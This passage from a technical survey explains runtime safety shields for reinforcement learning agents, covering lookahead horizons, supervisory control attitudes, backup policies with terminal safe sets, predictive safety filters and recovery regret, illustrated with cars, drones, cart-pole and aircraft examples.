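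Massiani and colleagues prove that the penalty can be any amount above the minimum without changing the best safe policy, but they warn that in practice very large penalties can cause numerical problems and discourage exploration. Thomas and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in their experiments, where raising the penalty C reduced violations but slowed learning.

Since an agent rarely has a perfect model, the paper extends the result to a model that predicts a set of possible next states. The set must always contain the true next state, and the agent values each action by the worst state in the set. If the penalty is large enough, the agent picks a safe action in any state where at least one action has a worst-case value of r_min/(1 − γ) or more. If the model is very uncertain, there may be no such action, and the theorem gives no guarantee. The appendix also outlines a version for stochastic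 environments.

Thomas and colleagues tested a practical version of the method, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, on four simulated robots (Hopper, Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid). Cheetah must not touch the ground with its head, and the others must not fall over. The algorithm repeatedly gathers experience, fits several neural networks that predict the next state, and trains the agent partly on short sequences generated with these networks. Sequences of 10 steps worked slightly better than those of 5, so the team used 10 throughout.

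Compared with agents trained by four model-free safe-learning methods, the agents earned similar or higher rewards with far fewer violations over five runs per task. An otherwise similar model-based method without the penalty learned about as quickly but had more violations.

The results support using short lookahead to reduce falls, but they don't confirm the guarantee. The agents still fell during training, and nobody measured H* for these robots. The theorem also assumes the worst of the networks' predictions, but Thomas and colleagues found this too cautious, so the practical algorithm averages over them instead.

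### Where violations follow quickly, and where they don't

Braking is the clearest case for a short detection horizon, because the stopping time limits how far ahead the shield has to look. A similar argument applies to robots that fall soon after they lose their balance. In both cases the laws of motion limit the lookahead needed, and an engineer can estimate that limit without listing the states.

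A quantity that builds up slowly isn't necessarily a problem either. Giacobbe and colleagues point out that in *Assault*, not firing is still safe on the frame just before the gun overheats. The shield only has to block the last shot, even if the heat has built up over many frames.

A shield with a finite horizon can miss an unavoidable violation when the agent can't stop using a resource. Suppose a drone can fly for 30 minutes and must return to its charger before the battery runs out. If it flies straight away from the charger for slightly more than 15 minutes, it can no longer get back, but it still has almost 15 minutes of flight left. At 10 decisions per second, the violation is nearly 9,000 steps away. A shield that looks ahead 10 or even 1,000 steps would detect no violation when the drone needed to turn around.

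Other long delays come from a decision that the agent can't reverse, like the throw in *Bowling*, which settles the result hundreds of frames before the ball misses the pins. Such traps are harder to detect when the agent can delay the outcome. Suppose a boat is 900 metres upstream of a waterfall, between banks where it can't land, in a current of 3 metres per second. Without an engine, it goes over after 300 seconds. With an engine that can push against the current at 2 metres per second, it still goes over, but after 900 seconds. At one decision per second, the engine triples the horizon the shield needs.

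The drone's shield could check a single flight, the direct route back to the charger, and allow the drone to continue only while the battery is sufficient for that route. Simulating thousands of steps of every possible flight is infeasible, and the shield doesn't need to do it.

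## What should the shield assume about states at the edge of its horizon?

Every bounded check leaves some paths unresolved. They contain no violation within the horizon, but the check stops too early to tell whether one is now unavoidable. The shield still has to allow or block the action that starts them, so its designer has to decide how to treat them. The shields in the previous sections treated them as safe, which is why the car could accelerate into a dead end with H = 3.

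Control theorists studied this choice long before anyone shielded a reinforcement learning agent. *Limited lookahead policies in supervisory control of discrete event systems* (Chung, Lafortune and Lin, 1992) compares two ways of treating the unresolved paths and determines how far ahead each must look to match a controller computed offline. *Limited Lookahead Policies for the Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Moulton, Marasco and Rudie, 2020) is a tutorial that explains these results.

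### Limited lookahead supervision

In supervisory control theory, a supervisor restricts a system, called the plant, that changes through separate events, such as a machine starting or a part arriving. After each event, the supervisor can disable only controllable events that might come next. For example, it can keep a machine switched off, but it can't prevent a breakdown. The designer specifies which sequences of events are legal. If the requirement is purely about safety, an offline supervisor disables an event only where uncontrollable events could then lead to an illegal sequence.

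The 1992 method replaces the offline computation with a smaller one after every event:

1. The supervisor lists all sequences of up to N events that the plant could produce next. They form a tree with N levels.
2. It removes the illegal sequences.
3. It decides how to treat the "pending" sequences, which are the legal ones that reach level N.
4. It finds the largest part of the remaining tree that uncontrollable events can't leave.
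5. It enables the events that begin this part. Uncontrollable events stay enabled in any case.

The two "attitudes" differ in step 3, where an optimistic supervisor treats every pending sequence as legal and a conservative one treats them all as illegal.

Suppose a trolley stands behind a gate at the top of a sloping track. The supervisor can keep the gate shut, but once it enables the event "release", the trolley may roll through two sections of track, and both "roll" events are uncontrollable. On track A, a parked wagon blocks the end of the second section, so the second roll ends in an illegal collision. On track B, the second section is clear and the trolley stops there.

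With N = 2, both tracks have the same tree. Its only full-length sequence is release–roll, which is legal and therefore pending. The optimistic supervisor opens the gate on both tracks, and on track A the trolley can hit the wagon. The conservative supervisor keeps the gate shut on both, although track B is harmless.

With N = 3, the tree includes the second roll, and the optimistic supervisor makes the right choice on both tracks. The conservative supervisor still keeps the gate shut on track B because release–roll–roll is now pending. It needs N = 4 to confirm that nothing follows the second roll.

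| Window N | Optimistic, track A | Optimistic, track B | Conservative, track A | Conservative, track B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | opens, risking a collision | opens | stays shut | stays shut needlessly |
| 3 | stays shut | opens | stays shut | stays shut needlessly |
| 4 | stays shut | opens | stays shut | opens |

After the optimistic supervisor opens the gate on track A, it next calculates that a collision is two events away and that it can't disable anything to prevent the collision. In the theory, this is a run-time error. A shield without recursive feasibility fails in the same way.

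A conservative supervisor never has a run-time error if it has an acceptable option at the start. It enables an event only if every uncontrollable continuation ends inside the window, at a point where the supervisor can hold the plant. After the next event, each remaining continuation is one event shorter, so it still fits in the window.

### How long the window has to be

Lengthening the window never makes the optimistic supervisor allow anything new, or the conservative one forbid anything it allowed before. If an offline supervisor exists, it allows everything the conservative supervisor allows and nothing the optimistic one forbids. The conservative supervisor therefore never allows anything the optimistic one forbids, even if their windows differ in length.

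Two answers are therefore reliable at any window length. If the optimistic supervisor blocks an event, the offline supervisor would block it too. If the conservative supervisor allows an event, the offline supervisor would also allow it. Only events that the optimistic supervisor allows and the conservative one blocks need a longer search.

The two don't always converge on the offline solution as N grows, but there are conditions under which a finite window is enough. Let u be the length of the longest run of consecutive uncontrollable events in the plant. For a pure safety requirement, the online supervisor matches the offline one if

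- N ≥ u + 1 for the optimistic attitude, or
- N ≥ u + 2 for the conservative attitude, provided it has an acceptable option at the start.

The optimistic window must cover one controllable event and the longest run of uncontrollable events that could follow it. If the run contains no violation, the supervisor can disable everything at its end. The conservative window needs one more level to confirm that the run has ended. For the trolley, the longest run is u = 2 events, so the windows are 3 and 4, as in the table.

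If uncontrollable events can continue without limit, there may be no sufficient window. *Extension based Limited Lookahead Supervision of Discrete Event Systems* (Kumar, Cheung and Marcus, 1998) gives an example with two events. A controllable event *a* starts the plant, any number of uncontrollable events *b* may follow, and every sequence is legal. The conservative supervisor never enables *a*, because a run of *b*'s can reach the edge of any window, and the supervisor treats that run as illegal.

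The bounds also change when the plant has to complete tasks as well as stay safe. Moulton and colleagues illustrate this with an airfield in the middle of a three-by-three grid. Aircraft circle it clockwise, and no two may occupy the same section of airspace. The supervisor can hold an aircraft back, but it can't disable the announcement of a new arrival, and an arriving aircraft may wait for at most one controllable action. The original problem has no solution, because neighbouring controllers can send aircraft in faster than the supervisor can make room. They therefore limit the traffic, for example to five aircraft at a time, which gives a model with about 10⁷ states.

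In this model, an optimistic supervisor needs N ≥ 29. The longest dangerous path has 28 events, during which four aircraft spread out around the airfield until the announcement of a fifth can force a violation. No value of N works for the conservative supervisor, because the task counts as complete only when the airspace is empty, and another aircraft may always appear before then. If every safe arrangement of aircraft counts as complete, it needs N ≥ 33.

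The airfield never produces more than two uncontrollable events in a row, but these windows are long because the flights must also remain able to finish. If safety were the only requirement, the earlier bounds would give windows of 3 and 4, but a supervisor could then satisfy the rules by disabling every movement and leaving all the aircraft stopped in mid-air.

### Stopping the search early

Searching a tree with 29 levels takes a lot of computation, because even with two possible events at each point, it has more than 500 million full-length sequences. In 1994, Chung, Lafortune and Lin proposed variable lookahead, which stops following a sequence as soon as its outcome is settled.

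Moulton and colleagues describe the method using three costs. A sequence costs 0 if it reaches a point where the task is complete and no uncontrollable event can follow. It costs infinity if it can no longer be part of any legal sequence. If it reaches level N without either result, its cost is "undecided", which ranks between 0 and infinity. The supervisor then works back towards the present, taking the worst cost among the uncontrollable events wherever one can occur, and the best cost among the controllable events elsewhere. In simulations, this method explored much less of the tree than the fixed-window version.

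Variable lookahead keeps undecided cases separate instead of labelling them all legal or all illegal in advance. It can't settle a case that depends on events beyond the window, but its designers also tested a version with no limit on the window, which worked best on average in their simulations.

*Variable lookahead supervisory control with state information* (Hadj-Alouane, Lafortune and Lin, 1994) extended the approach to supervisors that know the plant's state as well as the sequence of events. Different sequences often lead to the same state, and the supervisor can then reuse the result it already found for that state. In the example with a and b, the plant can return to the same state after each b. Once the search finds that this state leads only to itself, the search can stop and the supervisor can enable a, which the conservative supervisor could not do with a window of any length.

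This search gives the same answer as the offline computation if its depth is unlimited, and it always ends in a finite system. But in the worst case it has to visit every state, which lookahead was meant to avoid.

All these results assume that the supervisor observes every event. The same team dropped this assumption in *Centralized and Distributed Algorithms for On-Line Synthesis of Maximal Control Policies* (Ben Hadj-Alouane, Lafortune and Lin, 1996) and found that only the conservative attitude then works with a limited window. Under the optimistic attitude, the plant can pass the edge of the window through events that the supervisor doesn't observe, and the supervisor can no longer tell which states are possible. The conservative supervisor is also no longer guaranteed to allow at least as much when the window grows. In one example, a window of 4 permits a sequence that a window of 5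 does not.

Researchers still use the conservative and optimistic attitudes for uncertainty about the present. *Deterministic and Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks* (2026) applies them to a supervisor whose observations an attacker may have altered. A conservative supervisor enables an event if nothing bad can happen in any situation that fits the observations, and an optimistic one enables it if something good may happen.

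### Assuming that anything may follow

Kumar and colleagues avoid choosing between the attitudes by extending the tree instead of cutting it off. Their supervisor assumes that any sequence of events may follow the first N events, even one the plant can't produce, and applies the legal rules to the extended sequences. This requires rules that apply to any sequence, but no model of the plant beyond the window.

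In the example with a and b, this supervisor enables a with a window of only 1. It has to assume that any number of b's may follow, but the rules permit all of them. The event a could also recur in the extended sequences, but the supervisor can disable it.

For a pure safety requirement, Kumar and colleagues prove that the extension-based supervisor

- allows at least as much as the conservative one with the same window,
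- never allows more than the offline supervisor, if one exists, and
- never allows less when the window grows.

It also matches the offline supervisor if its window exceeds the longest legal run of uncontrollable events by at least 2 and it has an acceptable option at the start.

When the plant also has to complete tasks, the extension-based method is worth at most one extra level of lookahead, because its supervisor with window N never allows more than the conservative one with window N + 1. For pure safety requirements, either of these two supervisors can be the more permissive. For example, suppose the event a can occur twice, followed by any number of b's, but only the first a is legal. With a window of 2, the conservative supervisor enables the first a because it can see that only another a can follow, which it can disable. With a window of 1, the extension-based supervisor doesn't enable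 the first a because it has to assume that an illegal b might come next.

Kumar and colleagues also applied their method to a database with two transactions and five operations in total. The supervisor has to prevent the operations from interleaving in a conflicting order. With a window of 0 or 1 it allows nothing, and with a window of 4 it matches the offline supervisor.

The method would add little to a shield against collisions. If a collision is an uncontrollable event, the supervisor has to assume that one may follow the window. No pending sequence is acceptable under that assumption, so the result is the same as with the conservative attitude.

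### From supervisors to shields

Plain lookahead shields, including the Atari shield, are optimistic. The bound from the previous section, H ≥ H* + 1, has the same form as the optimistic bound N ≥ u + 1 and holds for the same reason.

But u can't simply replace H* in a shield, because a shield can't always stop the system the way a supervisor can. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) points out that a standard supervisor only enables or disables events, and the plant determines which of the enabled ones occurs. If the supervisor disables every event that could come next, the plant stays where it is. An agent has to take some action at every step, and a moving car keeps moving whatever the shield forbids. The agent is therefore more like the air traffic supervisor that has to keep its aircraft flying.

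A post-shield can also replace the agent's action with braking, which a standard supervisor can't do. Reniers and Cai add this ability to supervisory control theory through "forcible" events, which the supervisor can trigger before an uncontrollable event occurs. The supervisor may then be able to enforce a specification that it couldn't enforce by disabling events alone.

Another difference is in which events the supervisor can disable. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) proposes studying reinforcement learning agents that don't fully comply with their supervisor, and calls this an important step towards a formal connection between the two fields.

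A purely conservative shield would reject every action in every state, because an agent can't halt and every path without a violation therefore reaches the edge of the horizon. The shield needs an exception for states that are known to be permanently safe. A terminal safe set, such as the states in which the car stands still, provides this exception.

A conservative shield allows an action only if the car can then stop before the wall within the horizon. If the action leaves the car at speed w, the car needs w more steps to stop, so the horizon must be at least w + 1. With H = 3, a car that starts from rest never crashes, but it also never exceeds speed 2, however far it is from the wall. The optimistic shield with the same horizon lets the car reach speed 5 and crash. The conservative shield matches the offline shield from H = 6, and the optimistic shield matches it from H = 5.

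A designer can also score the states at the edge of the horizon with a learned safety value, which estimates how likely a violation is from each state. This estimate may allow more actions than the conservative test and detect dangers that the optimistic test misses, but it can be wrong in either direction, so neither test's guarantees carry over.

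## How can a backup policy turn a finite check into permanent safety?

A shield doesn't have to examine every possible future if it has one safe manoeuvre to fall back on. This could be a direct flight back to the charger for the drone with the 30-minute battery, or braking for the car. If the manoeuvre ends somewhere the agent can stay safely forever, the shield only has to simulate it and confirm that it still works.

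*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Online Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) builds a shield for robots on this principle. Later papers call the approach model predictive shielding. The shield needs a backup policy, which is a simple controller it can switch to. It also needs a terminal safe set, which is a set of safe states that the robot never leaves under a known controller. The usual example is the set of safe states in which the robot is standing still.

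### Simulating one way out

At every step, the shield does the following:

1. It takes the action the agent proposes and simulates it for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy. It inspects up to N states, counting the resulting state as the first.
3. If it finds a state in the terminal safe set before it finds a violation, it passes the agent's action on to the environment.
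4. If a violation comes first, or the N states run out, it discards the agent's action. It then takes the backup policy's action or, if the system is already in the terminal safe set, the action that keeps it there.

A state is recoverable if it passes the test in steps 2 and 3. The agent's action takes the first step of the horizon and the backup policy takes the other N − 1, so H = N.

Because the shield follows a single path, its computation grows in proportion to N instead of exponentially. If the model of the drone is simple, the shield can simulate even the flight home, which can take about 9,000 steps, before each decision.

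### The car with braking as its backup

For the car, the terminal safe set contains the states with v = 0 and d ≥ 0. Braking is both the backup policy and the controller that keeps the car in this set. Suppose the car is parked at d = 15 and the horizon is N = 3. Plain lookahead with the same horizon lets the car accelerate four times, which puts it in a dead end.

With the backup check, the first acceleration leads to distance 14 with speed 1. One step of braking then stops the car, so the shield allows the action. The second acceleration leads to distance 12 with speed 2, from which braking takes the car to distance 11 with speed 1 and then to a standstill. This standstill is the last of the three states checked and is in the terminal safe set, so the shield allows this action too. A third acceleration would lead to distance 9 with speed 3. Braking from there would take the car to distance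 7 and then 6, where it would still be moving in the last state checked. The shield therefore rejects the action and brakes, even though the car would have had plenty of room to stop.

A car with speed w needs w steps of braking to stop, so the shield has to check w + 1 states. With a horizon of N states, it therefore never allows a speed above N − 1. The table compares this limit with the worst crash under plain lookahead with the same horizon, where the car brakes fully as soon as it enters a dead end.

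| States checked (N) | Top speed with braking as backup | Worst crash speed under plain lookahead, H = N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | no crash |
| 6 | 5 | no crash |

A shorter horizon N makes this car slower but not less safe. With N = 1, the car never moves. With N = 3, it needs at least 51 steps to reach a wall 100 units away, compared with 24 for N = 6.

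### Why the guarantee doesn't run out

The proof that the shielded agent stays safe forever rests on three assumptions:

- The run starts in a recoverable state. Any start inside the terminal safe set qualifies, because the test then succeeds at the first state.
- The model is exact and deterministic, so the real system does what the simulation predicts.
- The terminal safe set contains no violations, and its controller never leaves it.

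The proof shows by induction that the system is in a recoverable state at every step. The first assumption covers the start. Now suppose that the current state is recoverable. There are three cases:

1. The shield allows the agent's action. It has just simulated this action and found that the next state is recoverable. Because the model is exact, the system arrives in that state.
2. The shield rejects the action while the system is outside the terminal safe set. The current state is recoverable, so the backup policy has a path from here into the set without a violation. After one step along this path, the rest of the path still leads into the set, so the next state is also recoverable.
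3. The shield rejects the action while the system is inside the terminal safe set. The set's controller keeps the system there, and every state in the set is recoverable.

The next state is therefore recoverable in every case, and so is every state after it. No recoverable state is a violation, so a violation never occurs.

With a backup policy, one successful check ensures that the shield will always have a safe action available. Plain lookahead lacks this property, called recursive feasibility. The path verified in the last successful check ends in a set of states where the system can stay safe indefinitely, so the shield can follow that path if the agent proposes nothing acceptable.

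The guarantee doesn't apply if any of the assumptions fails. With N = 3, a car that starts at speed 4 is not in a recoverable state, although braking may well save it. If the road is icier than the model predicts, the car may slide past the point where it stopped in the simulation. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) extends the method to random disturbances. The third assumption is the easiest to overlook. If running out of power counts as a violation, a drone can't use hovering as its terminal safe set, because hovering drains the battery, but it can use sitting on its charger.

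The proof also shows that a timeout is harmless, because Cases 2 and 3 don't depend on why the shield rejected the action. Bastani points out that the shield can therefore abandon a check that takes too long and treat the action as unsafe, since the backup policy is already known to work from the current state. A plain lookahead shield, by contrast, may run out of time before it finds any safe action. The backup policy must still produce its action on time.

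For the same reason, a small N or a poor backup policy can't cause a violation, though it does make the shield interrupt the agent more often.

### Building a terminal safe set

Most terminal safe sets are built around an equilibrium, a state in which the system remains if the controller applies the right constant action. Bastani's examples include a quadcopter hovering, a walking robot standing upright and a swimming robot treading water. A parked car stays where it is, so its terminal safe set needs no further work. But an upright robot's equilibrium is unstable, so the slightest lean grows unless a controller corrects it. The robot will also never reach the equilibrium exactly, so its terminal safe set has to be a region around that state.

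Bastani uses a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) to hold the system in such a region. An LQR is a standard controller whose correction is a linear function of the deviation x from the equilibrium. The engineer approximates the system near the equilibrium with linear equations, then computes the correction that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort over all future steps. The same computation gives a function V(x) = xᵀPx, which is the value of this minimised sum starting from deviation x. In the linear approximation, V never rises from one step to the next.

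The real system isn't linear, so this holds only near the equilibrium. To find out how near, a program looks for the largest number ε such that every x with V(x) ≤ ε meets two conditions:

- x is not a violation, and
- V is no higher after the next step of the nonlinear system.

If V is at most ε now, it is then still at most ε at the next step, so the system never leaves the region. The program has to prove these inequalities for infinitely many points. If the dynamics are polynomial, it can prove them by writing certain polynomials as sums of squares, which can't be negative. This method may miss part of the largest possible region, but the region it returns is invariant.

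In the balancing-stick example from the third section, the lean x doubles at every step, and the robot can then change it by up to 1. Suppose the regulator pushes back by 1.5 times the lean. The next lean is 2x − 1.5x = 0.5x, so V = x² falls to a quarter of its value. The robot can push this hard as long as the lean is at most 2/3 in either direction, so these leans form a terminal safe set.

Outside this set, the backup policy can push against the lean as hard as possible. From x = 0.9, the stick moves to 0.8 and then to 0.6, which is inside the set, so a shield that checks three states accepts 0.9. A shield that checks N states accepts leans up to 1 − 1/(3 × 2ᴺ⁻¹). The winning region ends at 1, so each additional state halves the range of recoverable states that the shield rejects. Plain lookahead makes the opposite error and accepts some dead ends.

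### A backup policy can be learned

The recovery policy, the part of the backup policy that leads to the terminal safe set, needs no proof in advance because the shield tests it by simulation each time, so it can even be a neural network. Bastani runs the agent for a random number of steps and keeps the final state if it is safe, then uses reinforcement learning to train the recovery policy from these states, with a reward for reaching the terminal safe set. A better recovery policy can recover from more states, so the shield leaves more decisions to the agent.

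A learned policy can come close to the best possible result. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one for a simple model of a wheeled vehicle. With a 3-second horizon and a speed of 5 metres per second, the recoverable states covered 98.18% of the winning region, which the researchers computed numerically on a grid of 256 by 241 points.

Once the shield hands control to the regulator, the regulator must keep the same target equilibrium until the agent takes over again. A cart that balances a pole, for example, has a different equilibrium at each position along its track, each with its own invariant region. The proof of invariance holds for a controller with one fixed target. If the target moved with the cart, the controller would change at every step and the proof would no longer apply.

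### The cart-pole experiments

Bastani tested the shield on this system, known as the cart-pole. The cart had to travel to the right while the pole leaned no more than 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees. The agent and the recovery policy were small neural networks trained on runs of 200 steps.

In 100 test runs of the same length, the agent was always safe without a shield. In runs of 1,000 steps, the cart reached positions that the agent had never seen in training, and only 45% of the states it visited were safe. With a shield that checked N = 100 states, every state it visited was safe. In these runs, the shield eventually stopped accepting the agent's actions and left the regulator to balance the pole.

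With N = 0, no action can pass the check, so the regulator kept the pole upright but the cart made no progress. Raising N to 25 greatly increased the reward, and the results for N = 75 and N = 100 were similar. Choosing an action took 26 milliseconds on average with N = 100, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for the agent alone.

Proving safety in advance took far more computing time. Bastani ran an existing verification algorithm on a cart-pole policy, and it took about 24 minutes to cover 25 steps. The time grew about a hundredfold between 10 and 20 steps. At that rate, 200 steps would take more than 10³⁰ years.

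In a second experiment, a simulated bicycle had to get past two obstacles. The unshielded agent was safe in 97% of the states it visited, but in only 42% after Bastani enlarged the obstacles. The shielded agent was safe in every state it visited.

The proof predicts these perfect scores, since the shield had an accurate model of the simulated system. They show that the method runs on these problems, but they don't test what happens when the model is wrong. The proof also has a small gap for the cart-pole, because its equations aren't polynomial and Bastani verified the regulator on a degree-5 polynomial approximation. The paper also gives starting angles of up to 0.5 radians, more than three times the safety limit. This is probably a misprint, because the unshielded agent couldn't otherwise have been safe in every state.

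### Simplex, an older design with the same parts

Engineers were pairing untrusted controllers with trusted ones before anyone applied the idea to reinforcement learning. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches from an unverified high-performance controller to a simple safe one when necessary. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft ground-collision avoidance system whose backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

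Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain that in the traditional Simplex architecture, the safe controller stays in charge forever after a switch. Their *Neural Simplex Architecture* adds a way to switch back. Bastani's shield can return control to the agent at any step.

Traditional Simplex also requires advance proof that the safe controller works. Bastani's method needs such a proof only for the terminal safe set. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) likewise replaces advance verification of the backup controller with runtime checks. In one of its case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

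### Letting an optimiser find the backup plan

The terminal safe set also comes from model predictive control, where planners often require a plan to end in a set of states within which a known controller can keep the system. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) use this "terminal constraint" to check a learning agent's actions in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*. They extend the method to nonlinear systems in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), where they call it a predictive safety filter.

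The filter has no fixed backup policy. At each step, an optimiser searches for a sequence of N actions that meets two requirements:

- every predicted state is safe, and
- the last state lies in the terminal safe set.

Among all valid plans, the filter picks the one whose first action is closest to the agent's proposal. If the proposal itself starts a valid plan, the filter passes it on unchanged.

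The car at distance 12 with speed 2 shows the difference. Suppose N = 3 and the agent wants to accelerate. Bastani's shield brakes to speed 1, and if the agent keeps trying to accelerate, the car alternates between speeds 1 and 2. The predictive safety filter holds speed 2, because that is the closest action that still lets the car stop in time. An optimiser can also find plans that a fixed policy would miss, such as steering around an obstacle. In return, the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the fixed backup policy for the check but let a planner choose the replacement action.)

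With an exact model, recursive feasibility holds because the rest of each plan can be extended into a new valid plan. After the system carries out the first action of an N-action plan, the remaining N − 1 actions still lead into the terminal safe set. Adding one action from the set's controller gives a new N-action plan that also ends in the set, so the optimiser always has at least one valid plan available.

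Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow a weaker kind of terminal set, which the system may leave as long as the set's controller still avoids violations forever. The added action may then take the system outside the set, so there may be no new plan of N actions. In that case, the filter follows the rest of the last valid plan and then switches to the set's controller.

They use a set of this kind to teach an agent to swing a pendulum from hanging to upright. The pendulum may go no more than 5 degrees past the top and no more than 60 degrees backwards from its hanging position. The terminal set contains all angles within 30 degrees of hanging straight down, at speeds of up to 30 degrees per second, and its controller applies no force. A pendulum moving outwards at 30 degrees leaves this set at once, but then swings back. With N = 20, the agent learned the task in 8 attempts, or about 30 seconds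 of motion, without breaking a limit. The learned policy broke the limits when run without the filter.

The terminal set can also grow while the system runs. If the optimiser has found a plan from some state, the system can stay safe forever from there, so that state can be added to the set. In linear problems with convex limits, all the states between it and the existing set can be added too. In a simulation of a mass on a spring with N = 10, the set grew from a small region to a significant part of the state space within 115 steps.

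### Systems that can't simply stop

All these methods require someone to know a suitable terminal set. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes this as a limitation of model predictive shielding and its successors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the system's dynamics from data but still assumes that the designer supplies a backup policy and an invariant set.

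If no terminal safe set exists, no shield can guarantee permanent safety. Whenever an agent can stay safe forever, the winning region is itself such a set, because a suitable controller never leaves it. If there is no such set, the winning region must therefore be empty. Batkovic, Falcone and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments*, reach a similar conclusion about their own controller, which they call "intrinsically unsafe" if the system has no known safe configuration. In practice, the hard part is usually finding a set that is simple enough to verify.

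Because an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses circles that keep clear of the terrain as terminal safe sets. If a path is collision-free and ends in such a circle, no state along it is a dead end. *Autonomous Active Mapping in Steep Alpine Environments with Fixed-wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) points out that the path may cross areas where the aircraft has no room to circle.

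*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a level 180-degree turn as the backup for a modified F-16 fighter jet. The system, Guardrails, predicts how close the turn would come to a limit, such as a minimum altitude or a virtual fence. As this margin shrinks, the system blends more of the turn into the pilot's commands, and at zero margin the turn takes over completely. In test flights in September 2024, Guardrails passed all 14 test points, including attempts by the pilot to break the limits. A separate limit on g-forces worked by capping the pilot's commands, and the measured force exceeded it by fractions of a g because the aircraft responded with a slight delay.

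The radius of such a turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres and the half turn takes 37 seconds. An aircraft flying straight at a fence therefore has to begin turning at least 2.4 kilometres away, and its shield needs a lookahead of at least 37 seconds. After the turn, the aircraft flies away from the fence, which is enough if there is only one. Inside a closed area, it would have to keep circling. The aircraft can do neither once its fuel runs out, so a permanent guarantee would have to include a landing.

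Another vehicle may hit a car that stops in traffic, so Batkovic and colleagues count a stopped car as safe only in suitable places, such as a car park or an emergency lane. This can lengthen the horizon considerably. A car travelling at 30 metres per second stops in 6 seconds if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, but at that speed it needs at least 50 seconds to reach an emergency bay 1.5 kilometres away. Much of that route lies beyond the range of typical sensors.

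Limited sensor range is a problem even for a robot that can stop anywhere. *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* (2018) requires a robot to be able to brake within the area its previous plan showed to be safe, which sets a minimum for both its planning horizon and its sensor range. Batkovic and colleagues keep the whole plan within sensor range and assume that a new obstacle could appear at the edge of that range at any time.

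A pedestrian could still walk into a parked car, and a model that allows every possible movement would count this as a collision. Batkovic and colleagues therefore add a rule that pedestrians can't reach the position of a safely parked car, although they acknowledge that this is physically possible. They reason that a properly parked car "is not responsible for collisions with other road users". The resulting guarantee covers only collisions for which the car would be responsible.

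## How much task performance does a backup policy cost?

A backup policy that only brakes can keep a robot safe but leave it stuck in front of an obstacle for the rest of the run. Model predictive shielding allows an action only if the backup policy can still recover afterwards. This lowers task performance because it blocks harmless actions when recovery would take too long, and replaces them with actions that ignore the task.

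We can measure both losses in the car example. The car needs at least 51 steps to reach a wall 100 units away if the shield checks N = 3 states and 24 if N = 6, so the shorter check adds 27 steps. If the agent proposes accelerating at every step, the shield with N = 3 makes the car alternate between speeds 1 and 2. This braking adds another 16 steps, for a total of 67.

The agent can save the 16 steps by learning to propose holding speed 2, which the shield allows until the wall is near, but learning can't save the other 27. A perfect shield blocks exactly those actions that could take the agent out of the winning region. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that the best policy under such a shield gets as much reward as the best policy that never violates safety, whichever safe actions the shield substitutes. A perfect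 shield therefore doesn't reduce long-run performance, provided that the learning algorithm finds the best policy. It may not, because a backup policy that keeps interrupting the agent can prevent it from ever seeing how to finish the task.

### Recovery regret

Banerjee and colleagues measure the cost of the replacement actions with a quantity they call recovery regret:

RR = E_(s∼ρ) [ I(s) · ( V*(s) − Q*(s, b(s)) ) ]

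- ρ is the distribution of states that the shielded agent visits, with less weight on later steps.
- I(s) is 1 if the shield rejects the agent's action in state s, and 0 otherwise.
- V*(s) is the most reward the agent could still collect from s.
- b(s) is the backup policy's action, and Q*(s, b(s)) is the reward from taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards.

The difference in the inner brackets is the reward lost through one backup action. Recovery regret averages this loss over all visited states, counting it as zero wherever the shield doesn't intervene. It therefore doesn't measure any harm to learning. If an agent learns to stay so far from an obstacle that the shield never intervenes, its recovery regret is zero, even if it never reaches its goal.

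### Planning the replacement action

Dynamic model predictive shielding, which Banerjee and colleagues propose as a remedy, keeps the check but chooses the replacement differently:

1. The shield simulates the agent's proposed action. If the next state is recoverable, the agent takes the action as usual.
2. Otherwise, a planner looks for the actions a_0, …, a_n that maximise R(s_0, a_0) + γR(s_1, a_1) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(s_(n−1), a_(n−1)) + γⁿQ(s_n, a_n). It considers only plans in which all the states s_0 to s_n are recoverable.
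3. The shield executes a_0 and discards the rest of the plan.
4. If the planner finds no plan, the shield executes the backup policy's action.

Here R is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and Q is the agent's learned estimate of future reward. Q lets a short plan account for distant consequences. In one illustration, a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, but a puddle on the right would reduce its reward. The puddle lies beyond the planner's n steps, but the robot still goes left because Q already reflects the puddle.

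Safety doesn't depend on the quality of Q or of the planner. The planned action and the backup action both lead to recoverable states, so the induction proof from the previous section still applies, under the same assumptions.

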